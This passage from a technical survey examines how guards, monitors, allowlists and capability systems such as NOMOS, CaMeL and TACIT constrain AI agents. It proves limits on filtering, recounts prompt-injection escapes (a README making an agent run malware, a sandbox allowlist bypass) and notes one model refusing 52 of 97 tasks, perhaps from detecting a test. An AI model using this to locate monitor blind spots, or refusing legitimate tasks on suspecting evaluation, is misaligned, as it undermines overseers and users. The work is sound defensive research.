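Amer and colleagues turn these arguments into a general theorem about exact guards, which make neither kind of error. Let $B$ be the set of outputs that a policy forbids, and suppose the model can produce every possible text. Then

$$\text{an exact guard exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

where "decidable" means that some algorithm always correctly determines whether a text is in $B$.

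If an algorithm can decide whether any text is forbidden, developers can use it as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can search through prompts and random choices until they find a combination that makes the model produce that text, and the search always succeeds because the model can produce every text. They then run the guard on that prompt and text to get the answer. An exact guard therefore provides an algorithm for deciding the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

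If the policy is undecidable, the guard must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, developers could list the correct answers for those texts in a table, and the guard and table together would always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So developers can keep correcting the guard's mistakes forever without eliminating them all. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

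The theorem applies to any guard that runs on a computer, including another language model, however capable. Adding randomness doesn't help, because every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some text. Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single algorithm can tell from the code of every guard whether that guard is sound, meaning that it never lets a forbidden text through. It may still be possible to prove that a particular guard is sound.

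Whether an exact guard can exist therefore depends on the policy. Amer and colleagues work through several kinds:

| What the policy forbids | Can a guard be exact? |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a banned phrase | Yes |
| Every false statement of ordinary arithmetic, and no true one | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes, by running them for that long |
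| Messages that would lead a perfect follower of instructions to do harm | No |

A denylist of shell commands belongs with the banned phrases in the first row, because its rules concern what a command looks like. Software can enforce such a list perfectly, even if the list has gaps. A rule about effects expresses what its author means, but a check on text usually can't enforce it exactly.

The result in the last row assumes a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with no limit on time or memory, so it isn't a theorem about persuading people. Amer and colleagues say that being easy to influence is not enough to make a person, or an agent that reads documents, such a recipient.

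### Watching actions instead of reading text

A monitor can often avoid the problem. With the program that runs $P$ and then deletes the files, a guard has to determine in advance whether $P$ will halt, but a monitor can stop the program if it reaches the deletion.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids. If the policy forbids a list of named actions, a monitor can be exact just by checking each next action against the list, provided it sees every action and can stop it.

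The monitor loses this advantage if the harm is in a text that the program delivers. Suppose an agent writes a script into a shared folder, and another computer runs the script that night. Writing a file is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to check the script's contents to decide whether to block it. If the policy on those contents is undecidable, the monitor can't always decide correctly. But a second monitor, on the other computer, can stop the script when it attempts something forbidden.

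So a policy that is impossible to enforce in one place may be easy to enforce in another. Dhuri's gate, for example, could block forbidden requests without evaluating the programs that sent them.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory behind these results comes from Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), who asked which rules software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a violation. His answer was that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that say some bad thing must never happen. If a run breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of permitted runs, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. A rule is a safety property if

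$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation $\tau$ can turn into a permitted run.

Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, a monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file. Once the program has read one, the monitor stops it at its first attempt to send a message. A simple list of forbidden actions can't express this rule because it depends on the order of events. The rule would suit an agent that has to read private files and has no reason to contact anyone.

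Several useful rules are not safety properties, including the two for which neither of Pérez-Acle's lists can be complete. A monitor can't enforce a rule that a customer who pays must eventually receive service, because at any moment the service might still come. It also can't directly enforce a rule against leaking a secret. A message reveals a secret if the program would have sent a different message had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's result to guardrails for agents and concludes that they can't enforce rules that compare several possible runs.

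In such cases, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that it can check. For example, it can block every message a program tries to send after reading a file. This prevents the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages, so an assistant couldn't read a user's documents and then answer email.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) credits Ligatti, Bauer and Walker with showing that a monitor can enforce a larger class of rules if it can hold back a program's actions and perform them later, instead of only stopping the program. For example, such a monitor could hold back an agent's payment until the agent has recorded the reason for it.

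Even for safety properties, Schneider's result assumes that the monitor controls the program and receives a correct and complete record of its actions, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The first assumption doesn't hold for some rules. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than a minute for a resource, because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

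The second condition brings back the problem of incomplete lists. Schneider notes that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, and that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An author who lists them one by one can miss some, as with any denylist. The theorem about named actions avoids this problem by assuming that the list of harmful actions is correct, an assumption that is doubtful for shell commands.

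### When a perfect filter exists but takes too long

An exact guard may also be too slow to be useful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies filters that have to work efficiently. Its proofs depend on assumptions from cryptography, mainly that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can solve such a puzzle with a set amount of computation, but nobody can solve it much faster, even with many processors.

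Ball and colleagues' main result is a proof that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. The filter's designers can test the model during training, but the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings once it is in use. The proof doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues consider the speed limit realistic because anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

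Two further results cover more powerful filters, including any filter that runs in practical time as cryptographers define it. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, they share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Operators of an untrusted model have to plan for such cooperation, even if it seems far-fetched.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there is another with similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient output filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result assumes that harm is hard to recognize, so that neither the model nor the filter can directly measure how harmful an output is. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognize.

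Ball and colleagues prove that filtering can't work for every possible model and every standard of harm. Their conclusion, that filters outside a model can't make it safe, goes further than their theorems do. They designed the models in their proofs to defeat filters, and for the last result they also designed the standard of harm. They admit that the models are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million.

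The result about outputs is also less worrying for an agent's actions than for text that people read. If harm can occur only when a machine carries out a forbidden action, a monitor on that machine can stop the action without recognizing the text that led to it.

### What the theorems leave open

Real models produce outputs of limited length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, such as a huge table listing the right verdict for every output. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit it is given.

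The halting problem also has a solution for any real computer, because a program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself forever. We can run the program until it stops or has had time to go through every possible state. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in $2^{131072}$ states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so nobody could wait long enough for the program to go through them all.

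Two other results suggest that the problem stays hard in practice. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that even with limits on memory and running time, predicting whether an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Pérez-Acle shows that if a rule covers only the first $T$ steps of a program, a check that is always correct must spend nearly $T$ steps on some programs, which is about as long as running them.

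**Simpler languages.** The proofs assume a language whose programs can perform any computation. If a language is restricted so that a guard can calculate from any program's text the maximum number of steps it will take, the guard can run the program in isolation and see what it does. Restricting the format of programs doesn't help if they can still perform any computation. Many tool calls are simpler still, since they contain only a tool's name and a few values. A payment call, for example, isn't a program, so ToolFence can compare its recipient with the user's request.

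Schneider describes an approach called proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a policy, and the guard checks the proof before running the program. The guard doesn't have to work out for itself that the program is harmless, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It rejects some harmless programs because they have no proof it would accept, but it never has to approve a program on trust. This approach could suit coding agents, which could write the proof along with the program. The user wouldn't have to trust the agent, because the guard would reject a false proof.

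Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. If an agent's job requires only a narrow range of programs, such a list may be possible even though perfect classification isn't.

The theorems concern checks that only approve or refuse a program. Evans points out that software can also change what a program is able to do. In the halting argument, for example, $P$ could change only a temporary copy of the files, so the real files were safe whatever $P$ did. Containers and other forms of isolation work the same way.

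A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still almost never be wrong in practice, because most of those texts may never come up. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any small probability $\delta$, there is a guard that lets nothing forbidden through and blocks a permitted text with probability less than $\delta$. This guard passes only the permitted texts in a finite set that covers nearly all use. They don't offer a general way to build such guards, and no single algorithm can do it for undecidable policies. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the theoretical obstacle rarely arises unless someone creates it deliberately.

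A low average error is less reassuring if someone does. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use comes from an adversary, $\sigma$ the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss that such an output causes. Then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \geq \alpha\sigma\lambda$$

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, even if the guard makes no mistakes with anyone else. The theorems don't determine $\sigma$ for any real guard, so developers have to measure it by having people or models try to get past the guard.

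## Do allowlists fail in the same way?

The denylists in pysandbox and vm2 failed because attackers kept finding routes that nobody had listed. Allowlists had a much larger trial in the programming language Java, which came with the Security Manager from 1996. It let people state what each piece of code could do and blocked everything else. Java's maintainers permanently disabled it in JDK 24, the Java development kit released in March 2025. Attackers had escaped from it many times by then, but the maintainers' main complaint was that it took a great deal of work and hardly anyone used it.

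### From applets to least privilege

Web browsers used Java 1.0 to run applets, small programs downloaded from websites. According to *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire Java's Security Manager (Mullan, 2021), the Security Manager at first let code already on the user's machine do anything but blocked applets from using the file system or the network. The standard library had only eight core packages, so its developers could add a Security Manager check before each dangerous operation.

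Java 1.1 gave full trust to applets with an accepted digital signature. The library was also growing quickly, so trusted code could now reach databases, programs on other machines and the internals of other objects. The designers decided this was too much access to give all trusted code. In Java 1.2, they treated all code as untrusted by default, including code on the user's own machine, and had users grant specific pieces of code specific permissions, such as reading a single file or connecting to a single server. Gong, Mueller and colleagues called the new policy "easily configurable" in *Going Beyond the Sandbox*.

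### How the Security Manager decided

When a Java program opens a file, several pieces of code are usually involved. The application calls a library, the library calls Java's standard library, and the standard library opens the file. According to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, the Security Manager allowed an operation only if every piece of code in this chain had permission for it. Let $P_1$ be the permissions of the outermost caller and $P_n$ those of the code that finally touches the resource. An operation that needs permission $p$ could go ahead only if

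$$p \in P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

This rule stops a program from borrowing the rights of a more powerful one. If a user's program had called Tymshare's compiler under this rule and named the billing file for debugging output, the Security Manager would have blocked the write, because the user's program had no right to write to that file, even though the compiler did.

The rule also blocks legitimate operations. Oracle gives the example of a utility that displays documents and needs to read font files. An application that calls the utility may have no permission to read those files, so the Security Manager would refuse. Java therefore let a piece of code raise its privileges for an operation, which meant vouching for it so that the Security Manager ignored the code's callers. If the code at position $k$ vouched for the operation, the condition became

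$$p \in P_k \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

Tymshare's compiler could have used this to write its own statistics while still writing the user's output with only the user's rights.

It is hard to find every place where code should vouch for an operation and to make sure that it is safe to do so. In *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable the Security Manager, Mullan and Buckley count more than 1,200 methods (named pieces of code) in Java's libraries that had to raise their own privileges. Even the method that returns the local date and time had to, because it reads a file of time zones. A mistake can create a confused deputy, and *An in-depth study of more than ten years of Java exploitation* lists confused deputies among the nine weaknesses that attacks on Java relied on.

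More than 1,000 methods also had to check for permission before they used a resource. The Security Manager denied access by default, but only when a method called it. If a library developer added a new way to reach a resource and forgot the check, any code could use it. The allowlist therefore depended on a complete list of dangerous operations, much as pysandbox's denylist did. Java's maintainers had an advantage over Stinner because they controlled the whole library, but they had to review every change to these methods and every new feature with the Security Manager in mind.

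### Why developers granted everything

Mullan describes a developer who wants a program to read files from only one directory. A single permission covers this, but the program almost certainly does other things that need permission, such as writing files, and the Security Manager will refuse those too. The developer has to work out everything the program and its libraries do and grant a permission for each sensitive operation. Java's policy language had no way to permit everything except reading other files, so developers couldn't write a denylist even when a very short one would have met their needs.

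The rule about callers added to the work. If a library needed to use the network, every application that called it needed that permission too, even if the application never used the network itself. The library's author could prevent this by raising privileges in the right places, but Mullan says the guidelines for doing so were far too complex to interest most developers. As a result, people often had to grant code more permissions than it needed, even though the system was built on least privilege.

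Even developers who wrote a careful policy could misjudge it. The Security Manager had dozens of permissions, and some interacted in surprising ways. Mullan reports that certain permissions let code combine individually safe operations to produce an unsafe effect, one that would have required a stronger permission if the code had requested it directly.

Most people avoided all this. The checks were slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Mullan and Buckley say that only a tiny number of applications turned it on, and that most of those "blindly grant all permissions to their code". These are the impressions of maintainers who wanted to drop the feature, and they give no survey, but other evidence supports them. A developer's post, Terse Systems' *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015), reports that people running servers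 also either disabled the Security Manager or granted every permission. In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), Coker, Maass and colleagues studied open-source Java programs and found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security features.

Java 17 began warning users in 2021 that the Security Manager would be removed, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. JDK 24 reports an error and stops if someone tries to start a program with the Security Manager on. Some of the Security Manager's code remains so that older libraries still work, and InfoQ (2026) doesn't list removing that code among the main features of JDK 27 or those planned so far for JDK 28.

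The maintainers now recommend containers, virtual machines and the operating system's own restrictions. Mullan and Buckley say they never recommended the Security Manager for sandboxing entire applications, but Oracle described extending the checks to applications as one purpose of the redesign. They also argue that the threats have changed, because applets are gone and most current attacks send malicious data to a trusted program, as the attacks on XStream did. By Mullan's count, the Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on an industry list from 2020.

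### "Allow these activities, but no others"

Python's developers had noticed the same difficulty. In 2014, Stinner wrote to them about the sandbox in PyPy, another implementation of Python, which requires users to write a policy for access to the system. He had heard that this was very hard to do, especially with a pure allowlist. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, replied that a sandbox that denies everything is relatively easy to build but also relatively useless. He thought the hard part was to "allow these activities, but no others", because code can often use one kind of access to gain more than anyone intended.

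Coding agents run into this problem quickly, because many of the programs they need, such as test runners and language interpreters, can run almost any code. Formal's *Allowlisting some bash commands is often the same as allowlisting all* points out that building a project can do the same, since the build may run code that the agent is allowed to edit. Permission to edit files and permission to build the project each look modest, but together they can let the agent run anything, and Java's permissions combined in the same way.

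An allowlist of commands can also fail when the check misreads a command. In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discusses an agent from the data company Snowflake that ran certain commands without asking the user. A prompt injection in a project's README got the agent to run malware, because the check recognized a permitted program but missed that the same line would also run something else. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison has seen similar lists of command patterns in many agent tools, however, and finds them "inherently unreliable". He would rather assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and limit the process with a sandbox outside the agent. In a later post, Willison (2026) agreed with another writer that such a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents that might attract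 an attacker.

The sandboxes Willison prefers usually contain allowlists too, but of files and network destinations instead of commands, so this is an argument about what to list. Those lists can also fail. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* an October finding that an agent could get data past the network allowlist of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used environment for running code.

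### Entries that permit too much

Defenders of allowlists can reply that none of these lists failed for the same reason as pysandbox. The harm usually comes through an entry that permits more than its author realized. Because the list is finite, a reviewer can check every entry and narrow or remove the bad ones.

Some allowlist entries are too coarse. ToolFence, for example, stopped many attacks by fixing the recipient and amount of a payment as well as the tool. Java's history suggests that fine-grained permissions aren't enough, because the Security Manager offered them and developers responded by granting everything. Developers needed rules that took little effort. Coker and colleagues tried two simple ones, which restricted how programs could change the Security Manager and raise their privileges. Enforcing these rules stopped a representative share of attacks on Java 7 without breaking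 the benign programs they tested, since those programs didn't do what the rules prohibited.

Versatile programs are a harder case, because reviewing the allowlist more carefully doesn't help if the agent needs a language interpreter for its work. The remedies are to replace the program with a narrower tool or put a boundary around it, as Willison recommends.

The remaining problem is upkeep, which did the most damage in Java. Inoue and Forrest, in *Inferring Java Security Policies through Dynamic Sandboxing*, tried to automate upkeep by learning the smallest policy that a Java program needed. However, a policy learned from a program's behavior will lack permissions for anything the program rarely does. In 2021, Mullan still named the lack of tools for working out permissions as an obstacle. Language models offer another way to automate the work, because they can read the policies that organizations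 have already written for their staff.

### Compiling a written policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. For example, if an airline's policy states that customers can't modify basic economy flights, a language model proposes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy. The model does this in advance. While the agent is running, ordinary software checks each call within microseconds, using only facts from tool results and the user's own messages. The agent therefore can't get a call approved by claiming that the user agreed to it.

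NOMOS has rules that block a call while some condition holds, and rules that block a call until some condition holds, such as the customer having confirmed a booking. The second type works more like an allowlist, because the software refuses the call if it lacks the necessary fact. But NOMOS as a whole is not an allowlist, because it allows any call that no rule covers.

The model's first attempts were often unusable. An online shop's policy requires agents to identify each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. NOMOS catches such mistakes by comparing each proposed rule with the descriptions of the tools. For example, it can detect that a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it, or depends on a value the tool doesn't take. These checks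 repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues compiled the policies with every check turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked properly.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be backward. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent that had run without the rules. In the conversations where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A test like this could have helped Java's developers, because it shows what a policy will break before anyone turns it on.

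**Customer service.** Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. The agent ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, to avoid grading the tested rules against themselves.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule, no defense | 66.3% | 30.8% |
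| Changes that broke a rule, with NOMOS | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed, no defense | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed, with NOMOS | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times. In the violation rates, a customer's "yes" counts as approval for only one change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without a defense fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, so the improvement is smaller but still large. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, mostly because the system refused so many.

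On the airline tasks, the ten compiled rules did at least as well as 16 rules written by hand, so a language model can apparently do much of the rule-writing. Its omissions are more worrying, because 21 of the 40 violations that remained in the shop fell under two parts of the policy for which the model had produced no rule. Like gaps in a denylist, the missing rules caused no refusals that might have alerted anyone.

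**Prompt injection.** Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. NOMOS's main rule there is close to an allowlist of targets. In banking, the agent may pay a recipient only if the user named them or they appear in the account's transaction history. In the other groups, most rules permit an action only if the user named its target, such as an email address, web page or hotel.

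| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | With NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat (Slack) | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Four of the five successful travel attacks only required the agent to recommend a hotel, so there was no tool call to block. The drops in completed tasks for banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance.

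Better upkeep wouldn't fix the collapse on Slack, because the user's request doesn't contain the information needed to write the right allowlist entry. A typical request there is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link that it found in the colleague's message, and an injected instruction supplies links in the same way. A rule that permits only targets the user named has to refuse both links.

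In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the injected text prompted the agent to make a payment, but the money went to someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost money. Yu and colleagues warn that a rule like this is only as reliable as the process that fills the history.

They compared NOMOS with Progent, which has a language model write a new policy for each request. On the same banking tasks, Progent let 5.6% of attacks succeed and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of the successful attacks happened when the user asked to pay a bill but didn't name the recipient, so the model had no account number to put in the policy. NOMOS stopped those attacks because its rule came from the bank's standing policy, but it also refused the legitimate payment in one of the tasks.

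Someone must still write the policy and, for each new field of business, define the conditions that rules can use. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they acknowledge that several clauses for the last three groups name what the attacks target. The results for those groups may therefore overstate how well the system works. Outsiders can't rerun the system because the company behind it hasn't released the software.

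Someone also has to update the rules when a company gives its agent a new tool, because the agent can use the tool freely until a rule covers it.

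## Do capability designs for agents hold, and what do they cost?

NOMOS did badly on the Slack tasks because its rules couldn't distinguish a link the user wanted opened from a planted one. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. It then tracks where each piece of data came from.

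### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL extends the dual-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
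2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only something in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which might require a trusted recipient. If the user's policy already trusts this address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

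Suppose the email contains an injected instruction to forward the user's mailbox to an attacker. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it can't add a forwarding step. The second model might still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. With only the dual-model design, the reminder would then go to the attacker, but CaMeL's policy check can catch the substitution.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and its capabilities are labels on data. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. They aren't capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense, because holding a labeled value doesn't give a program the right to do anything. CaMeL's interpreter is a monitor, but it has more information about each call than just the tool and its arguments.

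Someone still has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that users may tire of approving requests. Anthropic's experiment with human reviewers suggests that user approval is a weak final safeguard.

### What CaMeL costs

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.0% to 53.6%. When the tasks included attacks, the agent completed slightly more of them with CaMeL (54.5%) than without it (50.0%), probably because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to finish its own task. These figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which used CaMeL's published results because the team couldn't fully reproduce them.

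Other estimates vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) compared three defenses placed outside the model, including a version of CaMeL adapted from its released code. CaMeL let through the fewest attacks, none of 629, but also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 29 of 97. The other two defenses each completed 59. One of them was the paper's own system, and adapting CaMeL's code may have lowered CaMeL's score.

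CaMeL also uses more computation, because it runs two models and writes a program for each task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. With CaMeL, the median task used 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.2 times as many output tokens as with no defense. The averages were higher, at 3.6 times for input and 6.1 times for output, so a minority of tasks must have used far more tokens than the rest.

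CaMeL's main weakness on ordinary tasks is that it has to plan without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs a second one, and open that too. CaMeL can do this only if its plan already allows for the second file. Developers also have to add the format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the planning model needs it in advance.

Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

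### Several agents and newer models

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent delegates work to others. If the first agent includes text from a database in its request, the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. The second agent's planning model then reads untrusted text, even though both agents run CaMeL. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every such system has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

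Their extension, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data when agents communicate. The second agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's results. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each group of tools among several agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defense | CaMeL | multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: no defense | CaMeL | multi-CaMeL |
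|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused, perhaps because it detected that the setting was a test of prompt injection.

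The newer models lost much less performance from CaMeL than the older ones, which suggests that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5's score still fell from 88.4% to 67.0% with CaMeL, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

CaMeL also helped the newer models less, because they resisted nearly all the attacks without it. It lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points without measurably improving security. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. Whether CaMeL is worth the drop in completed tasks for a strong model therefore depends on how determined the attackers are.

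### What the plan can give away

A plan that no attacker can change may still leak information through the steps it takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about a few plans for agents like CaMeL. In one plan, the labels and monitor keep private notes from leaking, no matter what the second model does. Another plan has the same protections but leaks because its next step depends on a condition that should stay private. A monitor can also leak information if it shows an attacker the full contents of refused requests, but naming only the refused tool is harmless.

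This fits Schneider's result that a monitor can't directly enforce a rule against leaking a secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind and that their extension inherits the problem.

A program written in advance has the advantage that software can analyze it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plans into a simplified model with a finite number of states and check every path through it. One of their rules is

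$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

No path through the plan may send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example path that breaks it and can try again.

This method can also enforce some rules that Schneider's monitors can't, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. It doesn't contradict the halting problem, because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes the features that make programs hardest to analyze, and the simplified model lets any loop repeat any number of times. This simplification causes the check to reject some safe plans.

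CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is harmless. Tallam and Miller object that someone could trick a user into entering a malicious request, as in the ToolFence task where the user named an attacker's account as the landlord's. They propose screening requests for suspicious phrases, but that would be another denylist. For operators of an untrusted model, a more serious limitation is that the planning model could write a harmful plan without any outside influence, and only the policies would then restrain it.

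### Capabilities that a compiler tracks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system designed on the assumption that the model writing the agent's programs may help an attacker. The agent writes each action as a program in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, and the compiler checks the program before it runs.

TACIT uses object capabilities in Miller's sense, since a program can open a file only if it has a reference that allows this. The compiler also records in each function's type which capabilities the function retains. For example, a function that takes text, writes to a file $f$ and returns text has a different type from one that only transforms text:

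$$\texttt{String} \to_{\{f\}} \texttt{String} \qquad\qquad \texttt{String} \to \texttt{String}$$

The second kind of function is pure, meaning it has no side effects. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions. An agent can write a program that counts the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects a program that sends the contract over the network. The word count stays in a wrapper too. When the program prints it, the user sees the number but the agent sees only asterisks.

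If the agent needs a summary of the contract, its program can pass the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. The design therefore still needs one trusted model, though it can be a small one running on the user's computer.

The compiler also limits how long access lasts. A program can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would keep the reference after the block ends. Miller's forwarding object with a switch also allows temporary access, but someone has to remember to turn the switch off.

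Odersky and colleagues gave two models a software project with a folder of secrets. Each model had 120 trials that combined an ordinary task with an injected instruction, and 11 in which the user directly asked for secrets or made up a reason to see them. When the secrets were in wrappers, neither model revealed any. Without wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, 8 of which involved direct or deceptive requests from the user. The perfect score with wrappers mostly confirms that the compiler works as designed. The task completion rates are more informative. With wrappers, the agents completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without them.

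Writing Scala didn't lower the agents' scores much on ordinary benchmarks. On customer service tasks from τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Fewer than 8% of the Scala programs in the customer service tests needed correction, and the agent usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

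The comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo is less flattering. These are the shares of tasks completed, apparently while under attack:

| Model and system | Banking | Email, calendar and files | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
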